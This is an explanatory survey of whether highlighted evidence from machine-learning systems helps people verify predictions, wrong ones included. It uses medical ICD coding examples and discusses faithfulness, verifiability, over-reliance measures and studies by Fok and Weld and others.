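# Whether highlighted evidence helps people verify a model's predictions, including wrong ones

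## How people check a prediction against highlighted evidence, and how to score it

Many machine-learning systems show highlighted evidence, which is the parts of an input or source that the system marks as supporting its prediction. For example, software that proposes a diagnosis code marks phrases in the clinical note, an image classifier shades part of a scan, and a chatbot links to the web page behind an answer. A reviewer then has to accept or overturn the prediction. Verification means checking whether one particular prediction is correct, which is different from understanding how the model works in general. Highlighted evidence should make verification quicker and more reliable, but systems also highlight evidence for their wrong predictions, and a reviewer may find it just as persuasive.

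Hospitals translate each patient's record into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which insurers use for payment and researchers use for statistics. In an invented example, a program reads a discharge summary and proposes E11.9, the code for type 2 diabetes without complications. It highlights three phrases: "type 2 diabetes mellitus", "DM2" and "his hemoglobin A1c was 7.8", which is a blood test result showing average sugar level. These are real phrases that medically trained annotators marked as support for E11.9 in various summaries when Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 150 documents for *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. A hospital coder reads the phrases, finds nothing elsewhere in the summary about damage to eyes, kidneys or nerves, and correctly accepts the code.

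If an additional sentence further down, without a highlight, says the patient has numb feet from diabetic neuropathy, a form of nerve damage, the right code becomes E11.40 and E11.9 is wrong. The same three highlights are still accurate and still concern diabetes, so a hurried coder has as much reason to accept E11.9 as before. In one real record, both of Li and colleagues' annotators marked "type 2 diabetes" as evidence for E11.40, so the same words can support either code.

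### Where the highlights come from

An attribution highlight marks the inputs that most influence a model's output. One way to produce it is attention, which Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built into a model that assigns medical codes to clinical notes. The model learns a vector for each code and compares it with a representation of every short stretch of the note. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, then uses the weighted average of the stretches to calculate whether the code applies. The highlight marks the stretches with the largest weights. Other methods work on a model that has already been trained. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, divide these into back-propagation methods, which trace the output score backwards through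 the network to the inputs that affect it most, and perturbation methods, which hide or alter parts of the input and measure how much the score changes.

Extracted evidence is a passage that a system quotes from the input or a source as establishing the answer. The system is now often a large language model. Li and colleagues gave several such models the note, the code and the code's description, and asked for the exact spans related to the code. Their prompt repeated three times that the models should keep the original wording, but they still had to write an algorithm to match the output to the note. A prompt like this assumes the code is correct. If it asks for phrases related to E11.9 in a note where E11.9 is wrong, the model will probably find some. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, accounted for this when preparing training data by letting the model answer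 that it had found no evidence.

A system can quote a note accurately and still assign the wrong code. The system that Zhang and colleagues trained writes out the supporting phrase before the code. On one benchmark, 98.9% of its phrases occur word for word in the note, but only 57.3% of its codes match the annotators' when it can choose among all 70,000 or so. Some systems then check the codes against the evidence. In *KREL* (2026), a language model rates each candidate code as supported, possible or not supported by its evidence, and the system outputs both the supported and the possible codes.

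A citation points to a source, such as a document or a numbered passage, but may not quote any of it. Some systems search first and have the model cite passages by number as it writes, while others write the answer and then look for a matching passage. Unless the system also quotes the passage, the reviewer has to open the source to use the citation.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and verifiability

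Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Li and colleagues measured it by editing the notes and running the model again:

- sufficiency = performance on the full note − performance on the highlighted words alone
- comprehensiveness = performance on the full note − performance with the highlighted words removed

A faithful highlight has a low sufficiency score, because the model does nearly as well on the highlighted words alone. It also has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model does badly without them. For one attention-based model, the 200 most heavily weighted tokens (words or pieces of words) made up 11–16% of the text. With only those tokens, the model lost 10% of its precision on the fifty most common codes and 25% on the full set.

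Plausibility is how closely an explanation agrees with what a person already believes about the task. Li and colleagues scored it by overlap with the annotators' marks, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The same model's attention highlights scored 8.8, and the best language model's quotations scored 37.3. The two annotators scored only about 53 against each other, so neither figure is as bad as it looks.

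A low plausibility score may reflect a problem with the model rather than the explanation. Wang and Wang showed this with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose weights describe exactly how it works. They changed the weights so that the top-left corner pixel always had the most influence. Because the change raised every digit's score equally, accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The share of images in which the most influential pixel lay within the box around the digit fell from 100% to 0%, though the explanation was exact both times.

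Verifiability is how much an explanation reduces the effort of checking whether a prediction is correct. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that it matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. In one of their examples, a system answers a question about Albert Einstein's birthplace with "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives it, so the reader doesn't need to check further. In another, a system labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but readers can't tell from the highlights that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

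The diabetes code can show each property without the other two.

- Faithful only: the model has learned that patients with diabetes often take aspirin, and an attribution highlight correctly marks "Aspirin 81 mg PO DAILY" as what raised the score. A coder finds this odd, and aspirin settles nothing about diabetes.
- Plausible only: aspirin again raised the score, but a separate language model, prompted for support afterwards, returned the three diabetes phrases for the patient with neuropathy. They look right. They do not describe what the coding model did, and "without complications" is a claim about the whole note that no phrase about diabetes can establish.
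- Verifiable only: a search tool runs after the model has proposed E11.9 for someone else and highlights "metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, no diabetes". That played no part in the prediction and no coder expects it as support for a diabetes code, but it settles the question at once.

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) describes two extremes of explanation: an exact account in feature vectors too large for anyone to interpret, and a neat plain-language summary with no connection to the calculation. The second is more dangerous for a reviewer. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a plausible explanation as one that is convincing "regardless of whether the model was correct". *From Anecdotal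 Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) points out that an explanation can be correct when the prediction is wrong, and vice versa, and that visual inspection cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Four outcomes

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Prediction is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

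The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong predictions that the reviewer accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right predictions that the reviewer rejects. Both rates measure behavior. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as an action, not a feeling or an attitude, so a coder who distrusts the software but still clicks "accept" on a wrong prediction at the end of a shift has over-relied on it.

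*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases where a person first answers correctly, then switches after seeing wrong advice. This isolates the errors that the advice caused. It requires everyone to answer before seeing the advice, and it leaves out people who would have made the same mistake alone.

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly. When people only have to judge whether a prediction is right, that means correct acceptances plus correct rejections, divided by the number of cases. When there are more possible answers, people who reject a wrong prediction must still find the right one, as when a coder rejects E11.9 and has to find E11.40. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes, one 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Their model is right 10% of the time, and its explanations let both people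 recognize exactly when. Both accept its predictions only in those cases, but they finish at 82% and 55% because they classify the other 90% of images on their own.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and judgment. People follow wrong advice, and they also overlook what the machine fails to flag, such as a sentence about numb feet. According to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the risk is greatest when people know that the system generally outperforms them and have little time. But a coder can also over-rely on the system without being complacent, by reading three highlights carefully and finding them convincing when the prediction is wrong.

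### Why overall accuracy misleads

Write p for the share of predictions that are right, H for the rate at which the reviewer accepts right predictions, and F for the rate at which the reviewer accepts wrong ones. Then, for accept-or-reject decisions:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

If 90% of predictions are right, a reviewer who accepts all of them without reading scores 90% accuracy. A one-point rise in H, the percentage of right predictions accepted, offsets a nine-point rise in F, the percentage of wrong predictions accepted, so anything that makes people slightly more willing to accept predictions will tend to raise accuracy.

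In real data, too, overall accuracy can hide how people do when the model is wrong. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions, in which the model was right 77% of the time. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the model judge separately and a second person settles disagreements. The procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate overall, but it was 10.4 points better when the model was right and 11.9 points worse when the model was wrong. Even studies of reliance vary in what they report. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance.

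### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A reviewer can accept more right predictions by telling right from wrong better or just by accepting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for studying how well people catch AI errors. Its measure of discrimination is

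d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The model behind the formula assumes that every prediction leaves the reviewer with some impression of how well supported it is. Impressions of right and wrong predictions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer accepts whatever lies above a personal threshold. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, d' is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and at zero there is no discrimination at all. Lowering the threshold raises H and F together and leaves d' alone. A companion measure, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], tracks the threshold, with negative values for people inclined to accept.

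Here is an invented example with 100 proposed codes, 90 right and 10 wrong.

| Condition | Right codes accepted (of 90) | Wrong codes accepted (of 10) | Overall accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without highlights | 72 | 3 | 79% | 1.37 |
| Persuasive highlights | 81 | 5 | 86% | 1.28 |
| Revealing highlights | 81 | 1 | 90% | 2.56 |
| Model alone, every code accepted | 90 | 10 | 90% | undefined |

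With the persuasive highlights, accuracy rises by seven points, but the coder accepts two more wrong codes. Discrimination (d') falls slightly and the response criterion (c) moves from −0.16 to −0.64, so the main change is that the coder accepts codes more readily. The revealing highlights double d', but their accuracy only equals that of accepting every code unread, even though they let through one wrong code and accepting everything lets through ten.

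If people had accepted four wrong codes instead of five with the persuasive highlights, d' would have been 1.53, higher than without highlights, so a study with ten wrong predictions can't establish much. d' also doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is, so a hospital that fears a wrong code far more than an unnecessary second look needs to see H and F themselves.

In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of about 0.43, which means they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a c of about +0.63, which means they were strongly reluctant to accept the model's answer. The reluctance may be partly due to the procedure, because these people had already committed to an answer. Participants had also done so in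 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A coder who opens a note with the proposed codes already in place hasn't committed to an answer, so experiments of this kind may well understate over-reliance in the workplace.

### What to compare with

Suppose the coder in the example judges 75 of the 100 codes correctly without any software. Seeing the model's predictions raises accuracy to 79%, and adding persuasive highlights raises it to 86%, so the highlights account for only 7 of the 11 points gained. The model alone would have scored 90%, so the coder and the model fell short of complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone.

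A fair test therefore compares people who see highlighted evidence with three baselines: people alone, the model alone, and people who see the prediction without an explanation. Studies that leave one out are hard to interpret. Fok and Weld describe experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions but never made them better than the model's own. In all of them the model was much more accurate than the people, so people would also have improved by accepting every prediction without checking it. Fok and Weld also list three tasks on which people with explanations did better than both people alone and the model alone. On all three, people who saw only the prediction and the model's confidence did too.

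In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, people alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. With a gap that wide, almost any display that encouraged people to accept the model's predictions would have improved their accuracy. Lai and Tan also tested showing the prediction with a random heatmap. If random highlights raise acceptance as much as real ones, the content of the real ones cannot be the reason.

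## Theory: when an explanation can reveal an error

Random highlights may make people accept more predictions, but they can't help anyone find the wrong ones. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reviewer verify the prediction. They admit that this may look self-evident, but most research on explanations has instead aimed to describe the model's reasoning accurately.

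### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A system predicts whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a reviewer has to accept or overturn its answer. If the system outputs only "yes", the reviewer must either solve the maze alone or adopt a blanket policy of trusting or ignoring the system. If the system also draws the path, the reviewer can trace it and check whether it crosses any walls. The effort then depends on the length of that path rather than the number of possible routes.

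They compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science. Finding a solution to one of these probably takes a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but checking a proposed solution (a certificate) is quick. Graph coloring, for example, asks whether three colors are enough to color a set of dots so that no line joins two dots of the same color. For 20 dots there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign the colors, but checking a finished coloring only requires looking at each line once.

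A certificate guards against over-reliance because no valid certificate exists for a wrong "yes". If the maze has no way through, any path the system draws must cross a wall, and a reviewer who traces it will find where. But a broken path does not prove that no path exists, so the reviewer still has to search before answering "no". When the system answers "no", it has no path to draw, and a wrong "no" looks the same as a right one. The diabetes code E11.9 has the same problem because "without complications" also claims that something is absent.

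Partial evidence can still help. Fok and Weld expect that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would save enough effort to be useful. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one has the shortest route, they predict that showing a path only to the recommended exit won't produce complementary performance, because the reviewer still has to work out the other two. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would produce it.

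Highlighted text can also work like a certificate, as in their example of Einstein's birthplace. The passage also mentions that the family moved to Munich in 1880. If the system had answered "Munich" and highlighted that sentence, a reader would have seen that it described a move, not a birth. The highlights in their film review can't expose a wrong answer this way, because whether a review is positive depends on all of its sentences together.

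### Wrong for a credible reason, right with a bad one

Attribution highlights usually can't prove an answer, but they might still expose a flaw in how the model reached it. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a blemish outside the lung, a radiologist should doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps.

Models often make wrong predictions for reasons that seem credible. The film review does contain praise, and the patient with neuropathy does have diabetes, so neither highlight looks odd. A model can also make a correct prediction for a bad reason. For example, it may highlight a blemish outside the lung on the scan of a patient who does have cancer. A radiologist who rejects the diagnosis because of the highlight has under-relied on the system. Even a radiologist who avoids that mistake has to read the scan from scratch and saves no time.

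An invented example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose 90 of 100 predictions are right, and the highlights look odd for 10% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then sees 13 odd highlights, nine on right predictions and four on wrong ones. Rejecting all 13 gives 85% accuracy, which is worse than accepting everything, and still lets six wrong predictions through. Although an odd highlight doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, it can help the reviewer choose which cases to examine in full. Examining these 13 would catch four of the ten errors for about an eighth of the work of examining all 100.

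Some questions also can't be answered from the input alone. Whether a defendant will commit another crime depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. If 70% of people with identical records reoffend, a reviewer who sees only those records can be right about at most 70% of them, and no explanation drawn from the record can raise that limit.

### The 29 results

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they note whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the model together did better than either alone.

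| Did the explanation enable verification? | No complementary performance | Unclear | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The five successes were on trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Another five rows tested highlighted words, and none was a clear success. In the three unclear cases, mentioned earlier, showing only the prediction and the model's confidence was also enough.

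The chance of five randomly assigned "yes" labels matching all five successes is 1 in 118,755, so the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Fok and Weld classified the tasks after seeing the results, and some of the labels are debatable.

One debatable label is for an experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. People looked at a photo of a meal and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of its nutrients. The table classifies the explanations as feature importance and marks verification as "no", but one kind showed four meals that the system considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized. In one case the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which anyone could see by comparing the pictures. People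 recognized the system's errors better with the similar meals than with the ingredient lists, though they preferred and trusted the lists more. Someone who didn't know the results could reasonably have marked verification as "yes" or "partly".

Two rows about multiple-choice questions on long texts also got opposite labels. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave readers who hadn't seen the full text one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong one. This study is labeled "no", although people rather than a model wrote the arguments. An experiment by Bowman and colleagues is labeled "yes", and the only difference visible in the table is that its explanations were interactive. A conversation may well make checking easier, but Fok and Weld give no rule for how much easier it has to be to earn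 a "yes".

They also mention two studies in which explanations exposed errors so obvious that people and models did better together. The table marks one as unclear and leaves out the other, a think-aloud study by Valerie Chen and colleagues.

Besides their explanations, the tasks differ in whether they have a definite answer. All five successes did, while at least ten of the 21 failures involved outcomes that the input doesn't determine, such as share prices, loan defaults, incomes and reoffending. The table can't show whether a better explanation would have helped with those outcomes. It also doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones, so an explanation that halved over-reliance but left people slightly less accurate than the model would count as a failure.

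### What an independent test would need

Researchers would have to decide how verifiable each explanation is before seeing any results. People who don't know the outcomes could rate each combination of task and explanation, but it would be better to time how long a reviewer takes to confirm a right prediction and to refute a wrong one, with and without the explanation. Researchers need to time confirming and refuting separately because a drawn path helps a reviewer quickly confirm a correct "yes" but leaves more work when the path is broken.

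The experiment would then vary how much effort checking takes while keeping the task, the model and its accuracy the same, and the researchers would predict in advance how much over-reliance each condition will produce. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, came close with a preregistered study of mazes of varying difficulty. The maze with three exits would be another good test, since Fok and Weld have already published their predictions for it.

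More recent work still tends to explain results afterwards. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a language model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and 61% of people adopted its wrong answer.

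Xu and colleagues then sorted the questions by outcome, read them and concluded that suggestions help when they make the right answer easy to verify. Yet questions about long stories made up 10 of the 24 cases where people took up a correct suggestion and 7 of the 20 where they didn't. The researchers say that in those seven cases people had already formed a strong opinion from their first reading. That may be true, but a theory is hard to disprove if it adds a new explanation for each exception.

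### Two ways to judge reliance

Over-reliance and under-reliance, as defined earlier, depend on whether the prediction turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is the wrong standard. A bank might follow the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower might repay while the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, following the advice was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, even though the bank had no way to tell the applications apart.

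They prefer strategy-graded reliance. By this standard, a person relies on the system appropriately if they accept its answer when it is expected to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. If people are right 60% of the time and the system is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept its answer, and that remains a good decision even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

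Their two image sorters show another gap between reliance and performance. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, but one's final performance is 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the other's is 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5).

If the expectation behind a strategy is based only on the system's past accuracy, the person will always go with whichever of the two is better on average, so together they can't outperform the better one. Details of the case can improve on this, as when a photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The system's answer can also help, if the system is known to make few false alarms. Fok and Weld think the explanation rarely adds anything to these unless it helps the person verify the answer.

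Grading reliance by the person's strategy is the fairer way to judge a single decision, but it is less useful for judging highlighted evidence. A coder who is right 75% of the time might accept every code from a 90% accurate model without reading. That strategy is sound if the coder has only past accuracy to go on, but it means accepting every wrong code. An experimenter therefore still needs the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions. Luck matters much less in rates over many cases than in a single case, especially when the experimenter compares the same cases with and without highlights.

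### What the reviewer has to know already

A person checking a path through a maze has to know that the path can't cross walls. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain why this kind of knowledge matters in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. For an input X, they write f(X) for the true answer and g(X) for the model's prediction. Model error, z(X), is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. The reviewer has their own estimates of f(X), g(X) and z(X).

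Most methods calculate an explanation from g alone. Chen and colleagues prove that such an explanation can help people guess what the model will predict. But once people can see the prediction, the explanation cannot improve their estimate of f or z unless they have some knowledge of the task. The proof assumes that the model has already used all the information it has to make its best prediction, so an explanation made from the same model contains no further information about the truth.

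In their example, an alien who doesn't understand human language has to sort articles by topic. The model highlights "basketball" and predicts "sports". The alien can learn that the model connects the two, but can't tell whether that connection is correct.

People who know something about the task can use an explanation in two ways. They can judge relevance, or whether the model used the right information. Race, for instance, should play no part in predicting whether someone will reoffend. They can also judge mechanism, or whether the model connected the information to the answer sensibly. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because of a good education, education may be relevant, but the model probably has the direction of its effect wrong.

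These intuitions can mislead people. In one well-known dataset, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake hotel review. The fake reviews came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of a street or neighborhood. Chen and colleagues explain this after first saying that people know "Chicago" shouldn't count as a sign, so a prediction based on it is more likely to be wrong. Someone who relied on that intuition to check predictions would have rejected correct ones.

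Chen and colleagues also tested how intuitions affect agreement with a model. They showed 242 people invented profiles that listed age and education, and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000. A simulated model gave a prediction and highlighted one of the two facts. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels.

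Seventy of the others believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. When the model predicted a high income for a well-educated young person, or a low income for a poorly educated older one, and highlighted education, they agreed 91% of the time. When it made the same predictions but highlighted age, they agreed 84% of the time. A highlight that conflicted with their beliefs made them somewhat more doubtful, but they still accepted most of the predictions. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the predictions they doubted were wrong.

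The theory leaves out the effort of checking. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations have no practical use in tasks where people already know the right answer, because people can spot an error as soon as they see the prediction. But a hospital coder who would recognize E11.40 from the sentence about neuropathy may not read far enough to reach it. Fok and Weld's argument is mostly about cases like this, where the reviewer could find the answer but might not take the time.

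### Putting a number on an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it could improve a decision. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. Write s for the true state of the world, a for the action, u(a, s) for the payoff and X for the input. Then:

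- R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a, s)], the best average payoff without looking at individual cases
- R(X) = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | X]], the best average payoff after using everything in the input
- theoretical value of an explanation = R(X) − R(∅)

Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy that finds nothing, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. A perfect reading of their scans picks out 40 patients, 32 of whom are ill. The highlights alone pick out 30 patients, 18 of whom are ill.

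| Information used | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | No biopsies | 0.50 |
| Highlights alone | Biopsy 30 patients | (18 × 1 + 70 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.53 |
| Whole scan | Biopsy 40 patients | (32 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.62 |

The theoretical value is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. The highlights alone provide 0.03 of this, and a doctor can get the other 0.09 only by also using the scan. The patient numbers are invented, but Guo and colleagues got about the same total, 0.12, from real hospital records and chest X-rays. Each of the four kinds of explanation they tried provided far less than the total on its own.

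The behavioral value of an explanation is how much people gain from it in practice, measured as their average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff with only the input and the prediction. If doctors average a payoff of 0.55 without highlights and 0.58 with them, the behavioral value is 0.03, out of a possible 0.07.

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation of a given task. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. Explanations help only because real people miss things or reason imperfectly. R(X) − R(∅) therefore measures how much people could gain from reading each case well, but it doesn't show which highlights best help them do so.

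The proof does not cover a system that brings in an outside source. A question about Einstein's birthplace doesn't contain the answer, so a quotation from an encyclopedia gives even an ideal reader new information. Chen and colleagues' theorem has the same exception, because the quotation comes from the encyclopedia and not from the model. When the system quotes a note that the reviewer already has, both proofs apply, and the quotation can only reduce how much the reviewer has to read or direct their attention.

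Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, adding real heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the prediction alone, and adding random heatmaps raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from people accepting the model's predictions more often, which helped because the model was far more accurate than they were. A positive behavioral value is therefore not evidence that people got better at spotting wrong predictions.

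In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure. They too already knew the results, although a fixed calculation leaves less room for hindsight than a yes-or-no label does.

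### Where the accounts disagree

Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to be verifiable to be useful. In their view, an explanation can help just by tending to look different when the model is wrong. The reviewer who examined only the 13 cases with odd highlights benefited this way, though none of those highlights showed whether an answer was right. Even knowing how often the model is right in general can help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge.

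Fok and Weld's claim would be impossible to disprove if every useful hint counted as verification. They would face this problem if they replied that verification is a matter of degree and that an odd-looking highlight provides a little of it. Both sides could instead test a more informative claim, that evidence which settles the answer reduces over-reliance more than evidence which is only statistically related to errors.

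They also disagree about faithfulness. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to a single decision. They point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and construct an argument for it later, which can still be good enough to check. The full list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to verify a prediction. Guo and colleagues likewise treat faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient.

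Chen and colleagues give faithfulness a larger role, because people can judge whether the model used relevant information only if the explanation correctly shows what it used. They agree that a faithful explanation isn't enough, and suggest adding information about the model's errors, such as how accurate the model is when "Chicago" is an important feature.

People may not understand even a correct explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI's decisions, and their success varied widely even when the explanations were fully correct. Of those who got at least 16 of 20 predictions right, only about half could state the AI's rule.

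Whether faithfulness matters depends on how the reviewer uses the highlight. A coder who reads "no diabetes" in the note can reject a diabetes code whether or not the model used that phrase. But if the model proposed the code because of aspirin, highlighting the aspirin gives the coder a reason to look further. Highlighting "type 2 diabetes mellitus" instead hides the only sign that something might be wrong.

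## Rating studies: relevance, signs of failure and actionability

A highlight on "aspirin" can expose a wrong diabetes code only if the coder notices that aspirin is odd evidence for diabetes. Researchers could check whether coders notice by watching them accept and overturn large numbers of codes, but that takes time and money. Rating studies take less of both. A rater sees a prediction with its highlighted evidence and scores the evidence against a written rubric, but doesn't have to accept or overturn the prediction. Some studies use a formula or a language model to do the scoring.

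Rubrics for highlighted evidence can test three different qualities:

- Relevance criterion: does the highlighted material bear on the prediction under review?
- Failure-indicator criterion: does the explanation look different, and worse, when the prediction is wrong?
- Actionability criterion: does the explanation let the reviewer take the next step, such as confirming, correcting or escalating?

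A highlight can meet one of the three criteria without meeting the others. For the patient with neuropathy, "type 2 diabetes mellitus" is relevant to the wrong code E11.9, but it would look the same beside a correct E11.9, so it gives no sign of failure. "Aspirin" isn't relevant, but if the model highlights it mostly when it is wrong, the word is a useful warning, even though it doesn't tell the coder which code to enter instead. The sentence about numb feet meets all three criteria because it concerns complications, contradicts "without complications" and points to E11.40.

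### Relevance ratings for medical codes

Mullenbach and colleagues tested their attention highlights by asking a clinician whether the highlighted text explained the code. For each of 100 examples, four methods each selected a four-word phrase from the discharge summary, plus the five words on either side. The clinician read the four snippets next to the code and marked the useful ones "informative" or "highly informative". Wood-Doughty and colleagues later reanalyzed the marks, counting both labels together.

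| How the method chose the snippet | Informative, as published (of 100) | Informative, reanalysis (of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 46 | 54 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 48 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 43 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 46 |

In the original study, attention received the most "highly informative" marks, but the similarity method did slightly better on "informative". The similarity method searches the note for the four words closest to the code's official description, without using the coding model. For E11.9, it would probably pick "type 2 diabetes mellitus" whether or not the patient had neuropathy. Its high score suggests that the clinician was largely rating how well a snippet matched the name of the code. Neither study separates the ratings for right codes from those for wrong ones.

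The two columns differ because the surviving files no longer recorded which method produced each snippet. Wood-Doughty and colleagues rebuilt the methods and assigned each snippet to whichever gave it the most weight, which left inconsistencies in six of the 99 examples. One method's score changed by ten points, nearly as much as the twelve-point gap between the best and worst published scores, so small differences between methods mean little.

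They also wanted to rate a new explanation method, a simple linear model that imitates the attention model, without asking the clinician again. They trained a classifier to predict the clinician's marks, and it correctly predicted the marks for 67.2% of the snippets it hadn't seen. Since the clinician had marked only 42% of snippets as informative, always answering "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time. When they held out all four snippets from an example together, the classifier's accuracy fell to 60.6%, barely above that 58%.

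This classifier labeled 65 of the imitation model's 99 snippets as informative, compared with 48 for the attention model it imitated. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges overlapped, at 39–59 and 34–52. The 65 is a guess about what one clinician would have said, and a weak basis for preferring either method.

### Overlap with human highlights

If people have already marked the evidence in a set of notes, a program can score new highlights by comparing them with those marks. Let H be the words that people marked and M the words that the system highlighted:

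- precision = |H ∩ M| / |M|, the share of highlighted words that people also marked
- recall = |H ∩ M| / |H|, the share of marked words that the system also highlighted
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- intersection over union = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Suppose coders marked the four words "type 2 diabetes mellitus" and the system highlighted "diabetes", "mellitus" and "metformin". Two words overlap, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, F1 is 0.57 and intersection over union is 2/5.

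Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, argue that these scores don't tell a hospital much about how close the highlights come to the right passage. A coder often needs only to be looking at the right part of a long note. They therefore sorted each case into one of five categories:

| Match | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact | The system highlighted the same words as the coders |
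| Proximate | It found part of every marked passage, and any extra highlights lay within ten tokens |
| Partial | It found some marked words, but missed a passage or highlighted something further away |
| None | No highlighted word was in a marked position |
| Empty | The system highlighted nothing |

The researchers tested models on 61 discharge summaries. The best model found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, then read the cases with no match. In 46% of them, the words the model highlighted meant the same as the marked ones. For example, a note might mention a condition twice, and the model would pick the mention that wasn't marked.

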